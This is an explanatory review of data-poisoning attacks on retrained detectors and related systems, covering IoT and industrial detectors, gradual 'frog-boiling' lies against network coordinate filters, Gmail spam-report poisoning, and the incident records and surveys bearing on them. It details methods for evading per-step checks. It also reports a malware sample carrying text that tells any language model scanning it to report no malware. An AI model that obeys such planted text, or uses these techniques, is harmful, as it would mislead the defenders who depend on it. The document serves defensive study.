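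Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, studied detectors for networks of connected devices, such as cameras and household appliances. AutoML chooses and configures a model automatically, and "online" here means the model updates with every record. They poisoned a fixed share of the training records, from none to all, either by changing labels or by adding noise. They warn in the abstract that an attacker could introduce harmful samples incrementally, but they did not test a share that grew over time.

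With 40% of the labels changed, the five types of model responded very differently. Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell from 90% to 19%, while two others stayed at 94%. The precision and F1 scores of those two match those of a model that gives every record the most common label, so their accuracy probably held because they had learned nothing that the poison could damage.

The defence has a similar problem. An operator could not use it because it works only once the attack is total. It adds a copy of each training record, altered by the same method as the attack. The best defended model reached 91% accuracy when every label was false, but only 11% when there was no attack. A likely reason is that changing a false label again can restore the true one, whereas changing a true label adds an error.

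Nwokoye and colleagues also ran drift detectors, which monitor a model's errors for signs that the data have changed. None of the alarms coincided with a record whose label the attacker had changed. In one test with noise, 1 of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned record. With 40% of records poisoned, about 10 alarms would be expected to fall on poisoned records by chance, so the low count may have more to do with how the study matched alarms to records than with the detectors. Some models also triggered as many alarms on clean data as under attack. Drift alarms were therefore not a useful sign of poisoning in this study.

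The clearest evidence on a single poisoned period comes from image classifiers. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) corrupted one batch of training images, for example by blurring them. The attacker had no access to the model or to any other batch. The poison did not reduce performance on the other classes when the model learned from all the data at once, but when it learned the batches in sequence, the poisoned batch harmed both what it had learned before and what it learned afterwards. One poisoned period can therefore have lasting effects on a model that builds on its previous weights, even without further poison.

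Their defence saves the model before each batch and returns to that version if the new batch changes the network's internal activity too sharply. The limit is set using a clean batch from early in training. This defence is suited to sudden poisoning, but a gradual attacker could try to keep each change below the limit, as with any per-period test.

### What explains the differences

Limits on the detector's output explain part of the resistance to poisoning in industrial plants. In the later experiments, the network's last layer could only produce values between -1 and 1, so the detector could not learn to predict readings outside that range, however long an attack lasted. Normal signals ran from -0.5 to 0.5, and false readings within those limits were easier to teach, probably because the network already produced such values at other points in the cycle. Extra signals from related sensors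 are a less reliable protection. They blocked the poisoning of attacks 33 and 36 in 2020 but failed to do so later. PCA has no limit comparable to the network's output range, since chaff can turn a normal direction towards almost any flow.

Kravchik and Shabtai counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned detector still accepted clean signals, which also limits how large an attack can be. If the network makes the same prediction for a normal signal and for the attack, a fixed threshold of 0.2 accepts both only if they are at most 0.4 apart. This may be why the first experiments on long signals stopped at exactly 0.4. Later attacks reached 0.9, which is possible because the false readings are part of the network's input, so it can learn to make different predictions for the two cases.

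An operator could run the same check before putting a retrained model into service. It would help most with a detector whose threshold is fixed, because learning the attack then tends to make the model worse on normal data. With the PCA detector, poisoning reduced false alarms, so the poisoned model would have passed the check. None of the autoencoder experiments re-estimated the threshold after each retraining. If a plant re-estimated it each time, the poison might raise the threshold as well as change the model.

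The update rate determines how much each dose influences the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai found that the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, much as it does for a centroid detector with limited memory. A face template may contain only a few samples, so one false image can have a large effect. Frequent retraining also lets an attacker finish sooner. Keeping the schedule secret protects only partly, since an attacker can wait longer between doses than the longest plausible retraining period.

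The type of model matters too, although the evidence is thin. Kravchik and colleagues computed poison for an autoencoder trained with one algorithm and tried it on autoencoders trained with two others. They report that 28% and 40% of the successful attacks also worked on these. But they calculated those rates from 32 successes, and their detailed results list only 16, so the correct figures are 56% and 81%. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly how the operator trains the network.

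In all 70 settings, the same poison failed against a convolutional network, a different design that looks for short patterns in a signal. The poison lowered that network's residual by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack. The researchers never computed poison for the convolutional network itself, so the test shows the value of keeping the design secret, but not whether a convolutional detector would resist an attacker who knew the design.

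## Evidence from live networks and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used recorded or simulated data. Chan-Tin, Feldman, Hopper and Kim ran their frog-boiling attack over the real internet in 2009. In a longer 2011 version of the paper, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi, Hopper and Kim tried it against more defences. Companies and incident databases have also recorded poisoning in deployed systems, but none of the cases below clearly involved poisoning that grew over several retraining periods.

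### How computers estimate delay from positions

The target of the attack, a network coordinate system, predicts the delay between two computers from their positions, so that they need not measure it. The delay is the time that a message and its reply take, in milliseconds. The file-sharing program Vuze uses such a system to find nearby computers. The underlying method, Vivaldi, treats computers as balls joined by springs:

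1. A computer contacts another, which replies with its own position and an estimate of how accurate that position is.
2. The first computer times the reply.
3. If the two positions are 80 milliseconds apart but the reply took only 60, the first computer moves closer. If the reply took 100, it moves away.

In the software that Chan-Tin and colleagues used, each computer does this every ten seconds, so there are no retraining periods. Vivaldi itself doesn't check whether a reported position is true. Other researchers had therefore added defences, and the two papers attacked three of them:

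- The Mahalanobis filter looks at several quantities at once, including the delay and how far the other computer has moved since its last report. It rejects combinations that lie too far from the average of earlier reports, relative to their usual spread.
- The Kalman filter predicts how well the estimated delay will match the measured one, and rejects a report if the prediction is too far off. A group of trusted computers, which communicate only with each other, works out the filter's settings.
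- Veracity relies on witnesses. Seven other computers measure their own delay to the one reporting a position, and at least four must find the position accurate to within 40%. A further check rejects reports that would change the receiving computer's own accuracy too much.

### Small, consistent lies

The attacker first reports a position close to the victim's own, then adds the same small step at each later contact until the reported position reaches a distant target. The victim follows but never reaches the target, because honest computers keep pulling it back. The attacker has to wait for the victim to make contact, but the victim contacts other computers all the time.

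To test the Mahalanobis filter, Chan-Tin and colleagues ran their own coordinate service on 200 to 600 computers of PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. They let the positions settle for two hours before the attackers joined. When attackers made up 5% of the computers, the median error of the predicted delays reached 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without an attack.

Chan-Tin and colleagues also report an error of 28% after two hours, which is hard to reconcile with their more detailed results. In those, with 11% attackers and steps of 2 milliseconds, the error didn't begin to rise for four hours and was 25% after more than six hours. The two-hour figure may come from a run with larger steps.

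The longer paper compared several step sizes, all with 11% attackers:

| Step at each contact | Effect on the victims |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | Error begins to rise after 4 hours |
| 5 or 10 ms | Error begins to rise after 2 hours; with 10 ms it reaches about 60% by the 16th hour of the run |
| 50 or 100 ms | Error reaches only about 40% by the 16th hour |
| 250 ms | Attack fails |

As with growth schedules, very small steps cost the attacker time and very large ones fail. Medium steps did the most damage.

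In a variant of the attack, the attackers pushed one part of the network in one direction and the rest in the other. Chan-Tin and colleagues measured the separation as a ratio, which is 1 for an undivided network and 2 if computers are on average twice as far from the other group's centre as from their own. They tested the Kalman filter only in simulation, where attackers making up 20% of the network raised the ratio to 2.2. The filter flagged very few of the false reports, and the median error did not change, so an operator who watched only the median error would have missed the attack. They tested Veracity on 460 to 480 PlanetLab computers, where attackers making up 15% of the network raised the ratio to about 3 without failing any checks.

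An attacker can also use small lies to appear close to a victim, which matters if the victim prefers to download from its nearest neighbour. When attackers made up 11% of the network, one of them was the victim's closest neighbour 41% of the time, and almost 60% of the time after a day.

The PlanetLab tests were live in that the delays and their fluctuations were real, but the researchers ran both the victims and the attackers and did not attack Vuze's users. The attackers' share is easier to obtain than it looks, since in an open network one person can pose as many computers.

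It is less clear how far the result applies to retrained detectors. A coordinate system estimates positions, and its filter only decides which reports to use, so it is not a classifier in the usual sense. Chan-Tin and colleagues argue that an attacker can slowly widen the range of reports that a filter accepts. At 2 milliseconds a step, however, the attacker may not have needed to widen it. The Mahalanobis filter uses the distance a computer has moved since its last report, and that distance stays the same however far the computer has moved in total. The Kalman result also fits this explanation, since the attackers could not influence the trusted computers that determined the filter's settings, although they could influence the victim's past errors, which the filter also uses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that checking each step separately misses a steady push, but weaker evidence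 that the filters learned to accept a wider range of reports.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

The clearest account of poisoning against a deployed detector comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

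These attempts were bursts, and Bursztein's account doesn't describe each as larger than the last. It also gives no figure for how much spam got through as a result, so it shows that attackers tried but not that they succeeded. The spammers had less reason to go slowly than an attacker who faces self-filtering, because a "not spam" report can put a message the filter has already caught into the training data with the label the spammer wants. They instead had to get past whatever limits Google placed on user reports.

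Bursztein recommends three defences:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.
- Run each new classifier on the same traffic as the previous one and compare their outputs before putting the new one into service.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly.

Comparing a new classifier with the previous one is suited to detecting bursts like those Google saw. Because the golden dataset is fixed, it could also reveal gradual poisoning, but only if it contains examples similar to what the attacker plans to send.

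### Incident databases

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI called the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020). It labels each case as a real incident or an exercise by researchers. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on poisoning, lists two incidents and one exercise.

The older incident involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, a coordinated group sent it abusive messages until it produced similar ones. However, the attack took less than a day, and Tay was not a detector.

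The other incident, dated 2020, is closer to the subject. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to produce many variants of a single file. Many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and here too the researchers noticed because so much arrived at once. Some variants would not run but still counted as members of the family, so a malware detector trained on them could have learned from useless examples. The record lists no detector that did.

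None of the thirteen cases that MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026 involves slow poisoning of a detector. Five were incidents and eight were exercises. They mostly concern AI agents, hidden instructions to language models, and malware that uses AI services.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys could find attacks that never reached a public database, but their results differ enormously. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of their descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. One was vague, mentioning systems "retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training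 data. This could have continued over several retraining periods, but the description doesn't include how long it lasted.

Three years later, IO, a company that sells a platform for managing security and compliance, announced that 26% of organisations in its survey had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers in the US and the UK. Two other surveys from 2025, IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) and one by the research firm Gartner (2025), asked about attacks on AI more broadly:

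| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | A case of poisoning, in their own words | 1.4% |
| IO | AI data poisoning in the past year | 26% |
| IBM | Any attack that affected AI models or applications | 13% |
| Gartner | An attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% |

Poisoning alone can't be twice as common as all attacks on AI, so IO and IBM must have measured different things or questioned very different organisations. The 26% is probably too high. Respondents may have counted attempts, suspicions or ordinary bad data, and IO sells products to people who worry about such attacks. The 1.4% is more believable because the researchers read the descriptions, but it is based on two people, and the sample came partly from the researchers' own contacts. Neither figure separates gradual from sudden poisoning.

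Survey respondents may not know whether their training data has been poisoned. In a poll by the professional association ISACA, 35% of organisations could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them (*A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*). Attacks that use AI are probably easier to notice than slow changes in a training set.

A respondent told Grosse and colleagues that a single malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent called this "something kind of like a poisoning attack" but blamed a badly configured filter. The effect was unintended but resembles what the flood of ransomware variants might have caused, so people could easily confuse an attack with an accident.

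### Why few reports are weak evidence

These records don't rule out slow poisoning. The known cases came to light because they were large and fast, whereas a successful slow attack looks like ordinary drift. Suppose, for illustration, that each such attack has a 2% chance of ever becoming public. After twenty successful attacks, there would still be a 67% chance that none had been reported. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that even five had all gone unreported would be only 3%. The real figure is unknown, but it is probably low for an attack designed to avoid notice.

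The lack of reported attacks does not suggest that many are hidden, either, because attackers often have easier options. Gradual poisoning takes weeks of preparation and some knowledge of the detector. In one incident in ATLAS, a malware prototype included text telling any language model that examined the file to report that it had found no malware. Adding the text took almost no effort, though it did not fool the models that researchers tried it on.

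Many companies also have little that an attacker could poison. The respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said this was because outsiders could not reach the training data. But *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, concluded that all six kinds of attack it examined, including poisoning, are relevant in practice. This suggests that some attackers have the opportunity to poison training data, but it does not show how often they do.

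Even a company that suspects an attack may be unable to confirm it. One week of clean traffic after the flood removes the poison from the weekly network detector, so an investigator who arrives two weeks later finds an ordinary model trained on ordinary traffic. Companies rarely keep the old models and data they would need to find out what happened.

With those models, an operator could run the same recorded attack through each one in turn and check whether the attack's score had fallen steadily towards the threshold. A golden dataset could serve the same purpose if the operator stored the scores as well as whether each classifier passed. An investigator could use a steady fall to identify which weeks of data to examine, but it would not prove that someone had caused it.
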